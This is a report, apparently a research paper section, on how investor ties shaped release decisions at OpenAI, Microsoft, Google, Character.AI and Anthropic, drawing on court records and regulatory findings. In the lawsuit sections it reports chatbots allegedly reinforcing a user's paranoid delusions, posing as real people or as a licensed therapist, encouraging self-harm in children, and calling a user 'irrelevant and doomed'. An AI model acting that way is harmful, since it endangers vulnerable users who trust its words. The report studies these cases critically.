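According to Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*, two Fortune journalists saw the terms of the 2023 investment, and one of them wrote that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft" until it had repaid the money with a profit. That phrase overstates Microsoft's formal power, because Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI. The board did not consult Microsoft before firing Altman on 17 November 2023. Mira Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, called Microsoft executives Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman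 got the news.

By the next evening, Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary to support Altman. It estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key colleagues. Many employees were threatening to resign. If the board had held out, it might have been left in charge of a company with few staff.

Four days after he was fired, Altman texted Microsoft executives about who should join a new board. He asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, and Nadella replied "No". Scott answered one suggestion with "Strong strong no". The trial revealed that Nadella had objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that both had ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board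 later.

Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. The board did not always follow Microsoft's advice. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined it even though Smith had called him "too risky".

The objections Nadella explained were about competition, and nobody has shown that Microsoft wanted directors who would release models sooner. The episode may still have affected caution. The board fired Altman after accusing him of not being "consistently candid" with it, but within days he was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. A future director who wants to confront a chief executive over an unsafe release knows that a rich investor may offer to hire the chief executive and the staff.

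### The end of the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would abandon the capped-profit structure. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but that its approval rights from 2019 covered the change. OpenAI also needed to finish the change by the end of 2025 or lose a large investment led by SoftBank. Microsoft could therefore bargain hard over its share. The two companies first agreed on 32.5%, which SoftBank's money diluted to 27%. At the implied valuation of $500 billion, that stake was worth $135 billion.

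The nonprofit ended up with about 26% of the company it had once controlled. OpenAI's board also lost the power to cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. Since October 2025, an independent panel has had to make that declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032 whatever the panel decides.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business, and by May 2026 it had also given up its exclusive licence. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft are now capped at $38 billion. After that, further ChatGPT sales will benefit Microsoft mainly through its shares in OpenAI and whatever computing power OpenAI rents from it. OpenAI now has other suppliers, which should make it easier to resist pressure from any one of them.

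### A joint board for releases

Microsoft influenced releases partly through the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with OpenAI that the 2019 investment terms did not create. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a submission to the British government before its AI Safety Summit, and said the two companies had set up its procedures in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. When a model reached one, their teams wrote up its risks, the tests they had run and the safeguards they had added. The board then reviewed the model before its first release or before either company built it into a product.

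Microsoft said that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. It also ran its own second review of each finished product, because filters and other safeguards added at that stage can change how a model behaves.

On paper, this was a demanding arrangement for a minority investor. It gave Microsoft information about a model's dangers and a formal occasion to object. Boyer and Laffont's informed lender, who makes safety a condition of the loan, would want much the same. But the arrangement also divided the work of handling OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products between the two companies. Microsoft told the British government that it should read both companies' submissions together for a full account of that work.

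### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them and without the joint board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. This account comes from the New Yorker investigation, as summarized in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned about the test when an employee pulled her aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that "it just was kind of completely ignored".

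Microsoft has changed its account of its chat tests in India. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The first tests may indeed have used earlier models. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, later told the New York Times that the company had not used GPT-4 in India. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft then confirmed that it had.

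Testing a chatbot in one country first can be a form of caution if the company reads users' complaints. One user in India wrote on a Microsoft forum that the Bing chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Another said Microsoft should fix it completely or remove it. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what the chatbot was. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, said in 2023 that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", and later admitted that his team had missed some cases. It isn't clear whether GPT-4 or an older model generated the responses that users complained about.

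### ChatGPT and the revenue target

In 2022 the goal people at OpenAI cited most often was $100 million in revenue, according to notes Murati made at the time. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it before Microsoft invested again. Murati testified that Altman called the target important for "Microsoft's continued investments".

This is the clearest evidence in the exhibits that an investor's money came with commercial pressure, though the pressure reached the staff through Altman. He had his own reasons to want them to work hard, and citing an investor's demand is a convenient way to motivate people. He also seems to have needed little pressure himself, since in February 2021 he had emailed Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

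OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. McCauley and a fellow director, Helen Toner, found out from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner was used to being told little, but thought this showed that OpenAI's procedures for such decisions were inadequate. Altman said in his defence that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology, and that the board had discussed a chat product for months. He accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about this release.

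OpenAI gave Microsoft a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT's launch, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarized in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023). So an investor without a board seat heard about the launch before members of the board that was supposed to be in charge. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would upstage their own chatbot, while others thought they could learn from how people used it.

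The revenue target may have encouraged OpenAI to turn its research into products, but it doesn't explain the timing of ChatGPT's launch very well. The chatbot was free at first, and talks about the $10 billion investment had begun the previous summer. Microsoft's pressure is easier to see after the launch. In January 2023 Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman asked if he had a preference, and Nadella answered that "sooner is best". The $20 monthly plan went on sale on 1 February. The exchange was about charging for a product the public already had, so it shows an investor influencing a commercial date but not a decision about safety.

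### The Bing launch

A week later, Microsoft announced a chatbot for Bing that ran on GPT-4, a model OpenAI had not yet released. The Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unfinished model into a search engine. Early users got false, biased and sometimes hostile answers, so Microsoft limited the chatbot's replies.

In its submission to the British government, Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had tested the model extensively, and that a separate team of experts then ran several rounds of tests on the Bing product. Microsoft opened the chatbot to a limited group first, added filters, and linked answers to their sources. It also lists its limit on conversation length as a precaution, although it imposed limits of this kind only after the trouble had started.

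Besides its safety concerns, OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to ask Microsoft to wait. It had its own chatbot, and the Journal described tension between the two companies over their competing features.

### What the releases suggest about separation

In India and with Bing, Microsoft released OpenAI's model under its own brand, reportedly against OpenAI's advice, and journalists wrote about Microsoft's chatbot when it misbehaved. This is nearly the opposite of the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which Microsoft would have let OpenAI take the risks and the blame. OpenAI appears to have been the more careful of the two, as the main rival account predicts for a company whose whole business is at risk. But OpenAI was not especially cautious either, since it launched ChatGPT without telling its own directors.

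Having a famous name to protect had not stopped Microsoft from releasing a harmful chatbot before, either. In 2016, without OpenAI's involvement, it released a chatbot on Twitter that soon posted racial slurs and called feminism a cancer. Microsoft took it offline within a day. Competition explains the Bing launch better than any wish to escape blame, because Bing was far behind Google in search and Microsoft's leaders had worried about Google's AI since at least 2019.

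The evidence better supports a different version of the hypothesis, in which the structure passed on commercial pressure and divided responsibility. Microsoft wanted revenue and said so. Once Microsoft had a model, OpenAI could advise against testing or launching it but apparently couldn't prevent either. The joint board was supposed to address this, but Microsoft bypassed it at least once. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal authority to object, but Altman didn't tell it about the India test and nobody told it about ChatGPT.

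An in-house developer would have had a single chain of command, so its board could not have lost track of a model held by another company. It could still have failed to inform its own directors, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Separation seems to have made supervision harder here, but most of the failures also depended on executives not sharing information.

This evidence shows little about how much Microsoft's money increased or reduced testing. The investment may have paid for additional safety work if OpenAI would have been poorly funded without it. Microsoft might instead have built a model in-house, as Gates wanted, but its 2016 chatbot gives no reason to assume that it would have been more careful by itself.

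### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's suit tested Microsoft's legal exposure as an investor, but not its exposure for an unsafe release. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, that OpenAI had broken it by turning into a business, and that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach. The claim against Microsoft required proof that it knew of the wrongdoing. A well-informed investor leaves written evidence of what it knew, such as the email Scott sent colleagues in March 2018 when he heard about OpenAI's commercial plans: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

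MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed two other claims against Microsoft, for unjust enrichment and for interfering with a contract. She let the aiding-and-abetting claim go to trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes her finding of "considerable evidence" that Microsoft had "actual knowledge beyond vague suspicion of wrongdoing". Her finding meant only that a jury could reasonably have believed Microsoft had that knowledge.

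On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late under a three-year time limit. The verdict form covered nothing but timing (The Decoder, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory, but the judge agreed with its decision and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and promised to take it to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

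Microsoft therefore won without a ruling on whether it had done wrong as an investor. The time-limit defence would help it less against people harmed by a new model, because the limit for an injury claim usually runs from the injury or its discovery, however old the investment is.

### Suits over deaths and mental illness

On 11 December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams filed the first wrongful-death suit over a chatbot to name Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself at their Connecticut home that August. The estate says ChatGPT had strengthened his delusion that she was spying on him. Adams had never used ChatGPT, so she is an example of someone a company can harm without losing a customer.

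The estate blames GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024. It alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch a day before Google, and that Altman personally overrode objections. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the estate accuses Microsoft of approving the release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". The estate also sued twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors.

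*OpenAI, Microsoft Sued Over Mother's Murder By Son* (Kang, 2025) describes Microsoft as an equity stakeholder, but the accusation concerns its approval of the model rather than its shares. Microsoft could most obviously have given that approval through the joint safety board. If so, it faces the same problem Dow Chemical had with its toxicologists, because taking part in safety reviews gave the estate something to sue over. But if Microsoft knew that the tests were rushed and approved the release anyway, this is the strongest evidence yet of an informed investor failing to insist on caution. No court has decided whether the allegation is true.

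The case has moved slowly, and a hearing on what Microsoft knew could be a long way off. Despite an objection from the estate's executor, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the case with eleven other suits over ChatGPT in February 2026 and paused all of them until the group had a trial judge. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

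At least one later suit also accuses Microsoft. In March 2026, a law firm founded by Matt Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, sued on behalf of a Pennsylvania woman who said that long conversations with ChatGPT had made her mentally ill. Redmond (2026) reports in *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* that the suit accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of rushing ChatGPT out without adequate safeguards.

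Many plaintiffs have left Microsoft out. Lawyers in seven suits first asked for the San Francisco cases to be grouped, and those suits named only OpenAI companies and Altman. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), brought by a man who says he nearly died because of ChatGPT, also names only OpenAI companies and Altman. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), brought by a mother over her daughter's death, describes Microsoft as powering OpenAI's operations but appears to seek damages only from OpenAI's companies and Altman. The Florida Attorney General likewise lists several OpenAI companies and Altman as defendants.

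ChatGPT users have also sued Microsoft over its own business conduct, alleging that it undermined OpenAI by forcing the lab to use only its cloud. A judge dismissed their antitrust claim in September 2026 but refused to send the remaining claims to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. These claims arise from Microsoft's cloud contract, so separating Microsoft from the lab's releases would not prevent them.

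The harm suits don't show that separation protects Microsoft completely, or that the victims' lawyers think it does. OpenAI can afford to compensate a single family, so adding Microsoft and its lawyers to the case may bring more delay than money. Victims of a disaster big enough to bankrupt OpenAI would have a much stronger reason to sue Microsoft too.

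## The record on Google and Character.AI

Microsoft released OpenAI's model under its own name, in Bing. Google had built a chatbot by 2021 but kept it from the public. Two of the engineers behind it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year and released a similar product through a start-up, Character.AI. Google later supplied the start-up with computing power, and in 2024 it licensed the start-up's technology and hired both men back.

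### The chatbot Google kept back

De Freitas began the chatbot as a side project, according to Shazeer's interview in No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023). He recruited colleagues assigned to other work and persuaded people to give him their share of Google's AI chips. Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer (the design behind today's language models), joined him and helped build much larger versions. Google named the system LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications).

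In 2021 the two men asked Google to release LaMDA, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words, because people are used to words coming from someone accountable for them. Google still encouraged both men to stay and keep working on the technology. This account comes from a later lawsuit against Google, as summarized by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

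At a Google staff meeting in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI division, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong information and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai gave a similar warning.

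These remarks are good evidence that Google's leaders saw a chatbot as a threat to its brand, but weaker evidence about the 2021 refusal, which the leaders didn't discuss. Executives also have a reason to describe the delay as prudence when their staff ask why a rival released a chatbot first.

### Why the founders left

In a September 2023 interview published as *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), Shazeer recalled realizing that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". He said the answer was to start a company and "maximally accelerate".

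He had been less definite in April. When the No Priors hosts asked why Google hadn't released LaMDA, he said large companies worry about products that can say anything, and that he "would guess" Google had weighed the risk against what it stood to gain. Both times he was a founder talking to his own backers, so he had good reason to say that a start-up can do what Google can't. One of the podcast's hosts had invested in Character.AI, and the September interviewer worked for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led its main funding round.

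Fear of damaging its brand can affect which products a company builds as well as when it releases them. Shazeer told No Priors that assistants such as Siri and Alexa present one personality to the whole world, so they have to avoid offending anyone and end up boring. Character.AI let users invent as many characters as they liked. A more cautious company might never have offered that product.

He also explained to Wang why he chose companionship over more serious uses. He said an AI doctor would take a long time to launch because its maker would have to be very careful about false information. "But friends you can do really fast," he said, because made-up content is acceptable in entertainment. He wanted to push the technology ahead "right now, not in 5 years when we solve all the problems".

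This reasoning addresses wrong information, the danger Dean would later mention, but not the danger Google's employees had reportedly raised, that people would take a chatbot too seriously. Shazeer thought the emotional uses were "just terrific". He knew that some users were lonely or troubled, and gave the example of someone announcing that a video-game character was their new therapist.

### Cloud services, then a licence

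Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in November 2021 and opened Character.AI to the public about a year later. By March 2023 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Fortune (2024) reported that it had raised about $150 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Elad Gil, SV Angel and others.

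In May 2023, Google began supplying Character.AI with cloud computing, including Google's own specialized AI chips, and received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can later turn into shares.

By the summer of 2024, Character.AI was looking for a larger partner. It considered deals with Google and Meta, according to Huang's *Character, a Chatbot Pioneer, Mulls Deals With Rivals Google and Meta*. Fortune mentioned a report that Elon Musk's xAI was considering buying the company.

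On 2 August 2024 Character.AI announced a deal with Google at a reported price of $2.7 billion. Google got a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's language model, rehired both founders and hired several other key employees. It also gave up its convertible note, which could have made it a shareholder. Character.AI kept the app. Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, has since left Google again, for OpenAI.

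### Garcia's lawsuit

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI's parent company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He died by suicide in February 2024.

Garcia alleged that within a couple of months her son had become addicted to the app, especially to characters based on Game of Thrones. Some of the exchanges were sexual. He also talked to a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. He withdrew from his family, gave up basketball and did worse at school. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over, and Garcia said the company did nothing to verify users' ages.

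Her theory about Google closely matches the hypothesis that separation weakens caution, but in her account the separation was deliberate. She alleged that the founders set up Character.AI to get around Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand. They then returned to Google in a deal that left behind "a shell of a company".

Google replied that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In court it argued that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to aiding and abetting.

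Andreessen Horowitz had put in money but was not a defendant, a contrast that recalls Corning and Dow Chemical in the implant cases.

### The two claims aimed at Google

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before anyone produced evidence. At that stage a judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and asks only whether it could plausibly make the defendants liable. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let all but one claim go ahead.

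Garcia had already dropped Alphabet, Google's parent company, at a hearing in April, but Google stayed in the case. The dismissal left her free to sue Alphabet again, and the judge did not rule on whether a parent company could be liable.

One claim treated Google as the maker of a defective component. The alleged defect was that the app's characters seemed too human. Judge Conway said it would not be enough if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, since Google had published that technology for anyone to use. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. If all this was true, Google had helped build its models into the app enough to support the claim.

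The other claim was aiding and abetting, which requires knowledge, and ignoring warning signs does not count as knowledge. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA, and the judge accepted that someone could infer from it that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product.

Garcia relied on the cloud contract to show that Google had also given substantial help. The companies sued in *Taamneh* had offered everyone the same services, but Google's went only to sophisticated customers and, according to Garcia, were tailored to Character.AI's needs. Large AI labs usually need computing power on special terms, so their cloud providers may find it harder to use the defence that worked in *Taamneh*.

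### The other claims

Garcia made most of her remaining claims against all the defendants together. Google objected that the complaint didn't explain what Google itself had allegedly done. The judge found the complaint "not a model of clarity" but clear enough.

| Claim | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Allowed | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
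| Breach of a Florida law on sexual conduct online with minors | Allowed | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats were covered |
| Failure to warn | Allowed | Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Deceptive trade practices | Allowed | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Allowed | The defendants allegedly profited from the boy's fees and data |
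| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The conduct was not outrageous enough in law, and the defendants had not directed it at Garcia |

The negligence ruling matters most for investors but is the least specific about Google. The judge wrote that the defendants had released the app and could control the risk, but she did not consider separately whether Google could control it, which would have had to be decided at trial.

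The judge's ruling on unjust enrichment affects licence-and-hire deals. She found that Google's licence to a model trained on users' conversations was too indirect a benefit to support the claim. Direct access to the boy's data could support it, although she noted that evidence might show Google never had such access.

She also rejected two defences that would have ended most of the case. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She held that the app counted as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

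Veil piercing came up only for the founders, who argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia answered that they and the company were legally the same, and the judge gave her 90 days to look for evidence. Nobody tried to pierce a veil between Character.AI and Google. The claims that Google was liable as a component supplier and for aiding Character.AI depended on what Google had allegedly known, supplied or done, not on whether it owned shares.

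### What the order did not decide

None of this shows that Google knew the app was dangerous or helped to design it. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that the judge could not consider what Google had done about LaMDA's problems after 2021, or how Character.AI had changed the technology. Google may have thought that someone had fixed the problems, and evidence of that could have defeated the claim that it knew of the danger.

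Both claims also depended on how much of LaMDA was in Character.AI. Shazeer told Wang that his company had trained its own model with about $2 million of computing. If its engineers had started from scratch using published research, then by the judge's reasoning the component claim would have lost its main support. The research on LaMDA would also have been much weaker evidence of what Google knew about the new product.

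The dates would also have complicated Garcia's case against Google. Her son began using Character.AI in April 2023, and Google became Character.AI's cloud supplier in May. Google's chips could have powered most of his conversations, but they played no part in the decision to put the product online in 2022.

Google's research on LaMDA's dangers became evidence against Google, as Dow Chemical's toxicology work had against Dow. But the aiding claim also required substantial help, which Google could have avoided giving by refusing to supply a company that was selling what Google had thought too risky to release. A legal rule that makes a company hesitate before providing such help may do more good than harm.

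### Settlement and the state cases

The parties settled in 2025, according to Dupré, after Garcia's suit had set off a wave of similar ones. No jury heard the evidence, and the settlement doesn't show whether Garcia's account of Google was right, because companies also settle weak claims to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

Character.AI became more careful with minors after the lawsuits began. On 29 October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Legal and public pressure probably had a lot to do with this decision, but the decision came three years after the launch.

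State governments also sued the company. Kentucky's attorney general filed a suit that describes conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children, in which chatbots encouraged self-harm. Less redacted details became public in October 2026, according to *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026). Oberoi tested the app, could not reproduce the behaviour, and noted that the company had since added safety measures. If the allegations are true, a lawsuit over a child's death did not quickly make the product safe.

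### Bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The legal costs added to its losses, but the business was losing money anyway. In 2024 it spent $13.8 million a month on computing, while its monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million. By August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. These figures come from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media and summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

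At an auction in December, Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of just over $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the winning bid for the app was cash, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). The two sales would therefore bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than 2% of what Google had reportedly paid two years earlier. Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

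Character.AI, the start-up that Google left behind, now has little or nothing with which to pay court judgments. Families with unsettled claims would have to share whatever remains with its other creditors. Bankruptcy pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company but usually not against other defendants, which makes Google a more attractive target. Creditors might also ask where the $2.7 billion went, and they might be able to bring a fraudulent-transfer claim over any of it that reached shareholders.

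Character.AI asked the court to let it sell its assets free of all earlier claims, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, would then get the product without the lawsuits. An investment fund, Octave Fund I, set up Smirks and Pangs in November 2026 to make the purchase. Unless the fund gives it much more money, victims of any future accident may again face a company that can't pay them.

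State officials tried to use the sale to protect users. In a court notice two days after the bankruptcy filing, they asked for attention to child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions, but the company's draft sale contract included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). After more objections, the company, which had more than 2 million US accounts belonging to minors, said it would not transfer any under-18s' accounts to the buyer.

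### What moved outside Google, and why

This is the clearest AI case of a small company releasing a product that a famous one had refused to release. A founder of Character.AI said Google refused because of brand risk, and Google's executives said much the same about chatbots in general. This supports one part of the hypothesis, that a company with a valuable name is slower to release a risky product than a new company without one.

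The record also counts against the view that a young company will be careful because its whole business is at stake. Character.AI had one product and one brand, and it still offered that product to 12-year-olds. But its founders had left Google because they wanted to move faster, so their haste may have come as much from their own temperament as from the kind of company they worked in.

The case is much weaker evidence about investors. Google did not create Character.AI, and its reported financial tie began only after the launch. By Garcia's own account, Google had urged the founders to stay. Character.AI might also have gone to Meta or xAI instead, so a plan by Google to run a risky experiment under another name and then take it back would have left a lot to chance.

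Google benefited from the separation, although it had not planned it. Character.AI tested the product on the public and took most of the blame for its problems. Google then hired staff from the company and licensed its technology, but did not take over the app.

Google still received some of the blame. It was a defendant in a widely reported case about a child's death, and Dupré's headline on the bankruptcy called Character.AI a "Google-Tied AI Startup". But the headlines from CNN (reprinted in Egypt Independent as *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026)) and CBS News (*Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)) named only the start-up. A few headlines are a poor measure of how much reputational damage passed to Google, but they suggest that much of it did not.

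Google's caution did not keep this kind of chatbot from the public, because the engineers who wanted to release one could leave and find other investors. Google had no reported stake in Character.AI at the 2022 launch, so making investors liable for a lab's accidents would not have led Google to stop it. Such liability might have led Google to ask for age checks before signing the cloud contract in May 2023.

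## Release decisions compared across differently owned labs

Google held back LaMDA to protect its reputation, while a start-up without an established reputation released a similar chatbot. If separating investors from releases generally weakens caution, outside-funded labs across the industry should release models less carefully than units inside large companies do. Few companies build frontier models, so there are few cases to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known labs with technology companies as minority investors, while Google builds its Gemini models in-house. xAI fits neither group neatly, because Elon Musk controlled both the lab and the social network that carried its chatbot.

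### Investors without votes

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in September 2023 and another $2.75 billion in March 2024. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined the deal as a possible merger. According to its *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, Amazon could convert this investment only into non-voting shares. Amazon also became Anthropic's main cloud provider for some of its work, and it could offer Claude to its cloud customers and use it in its own services. It gained the right to advise Anthropic on significant business issues and to hear first about any possible takeover so that it could make a counteroffer. It could not block a takeover, whereas Microsoft could block a merger at OpenAI.

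Google's terms were similar. It held non-voting shares and loans that could convert into more non-voting shares. It had no board seat but could consult with Anthropic's managers on significant business issues.

Before Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, it projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). On the first day of trading, Anthropic was briefly valued at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), which made each stake worth more than $270 billion. Microsoft also committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, so it now has money in two competing labs.

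Investors without votes can still apply pressure through money. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, with $10 billion paid immediately and the other $30 billion dependent on milestones. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that the contracts let Google tie that $30 billion to revenue targets, though Anthropic blacked out the targets. OpenAI's staff worked under a similar target in 2022.

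The pressure from such a target depends on how badly the lab needs the money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. It could therefore probably have survived without Google's $30 billion. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can pay for only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

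Anthropic also relies on its investors to reach customers. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". An investor that also sells Anthropic's models would lose sales if a release were late, but would face complaints from its cloud customers if the model were faulty.

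### What the competition authorities found

The CMA asked whether Google had "material influence" over Anthropic. This is the lowest level of control that counts under UK merger law, and an investor can have it without any votes if it can affect the company's strategy and commercial aims. That would include a say over when to launch a product.

In November 2024 the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that Google had no such influence. None of the agreements required Google's consent to Anthropic's decisions. Other investors had the same or similar rights to be consulted, and their interests might conflict with Google's. Anthropic also bought computing power from more than one supplier. The CMA read a large number of internal documents and found that most contact between the two companies was technical, with no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google's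 interests.

This is better evidence about an investor's ordinary behaviour than the exhibits from Musk's lawsuit, because an authority with no stake in the answer requested the documents. But it still has gaps. The officials were looking for harm to competition, so they had little reason to follow up a disagreement about safety tests. Google's consultation rights were in a side letter that the companies first signed in October 2022, but the CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon. The decision also predates the $40 billion commitment and its revenue targets.

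The CMA reached no conclusion about Amazon's influence over Anthropic. It had no power to review the deal, whatever that influence was, because Anthropic's UK revenue was below £70 million and the two companies' combined market share was below 25%. In March 2025, after 15 months, it also closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI for lack of jurisdiction, according to the law firm Macfarlanes.

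US FTC staff found that at least one of the three partnerships they studied effectively barred the lab from releasing a new model before it was available on the investor's cloud. The published study doesn't identify the partnership. A term like this gives the investor a practical reason to know the launch date, and it could delay a launch if the investor's cloud wasn't ready. It could also make a staged release harder, because a lab that wanted to try a model on its own customers first might have to offer it to the investor's customers at the same time.

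The FTC staff also found that at least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and that investors could learn how the lab tested and deployed its models. Such an investor might know a lot about a model's dangers without having a vote on its release.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's share structure gives outside investors little power to order a release. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

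| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
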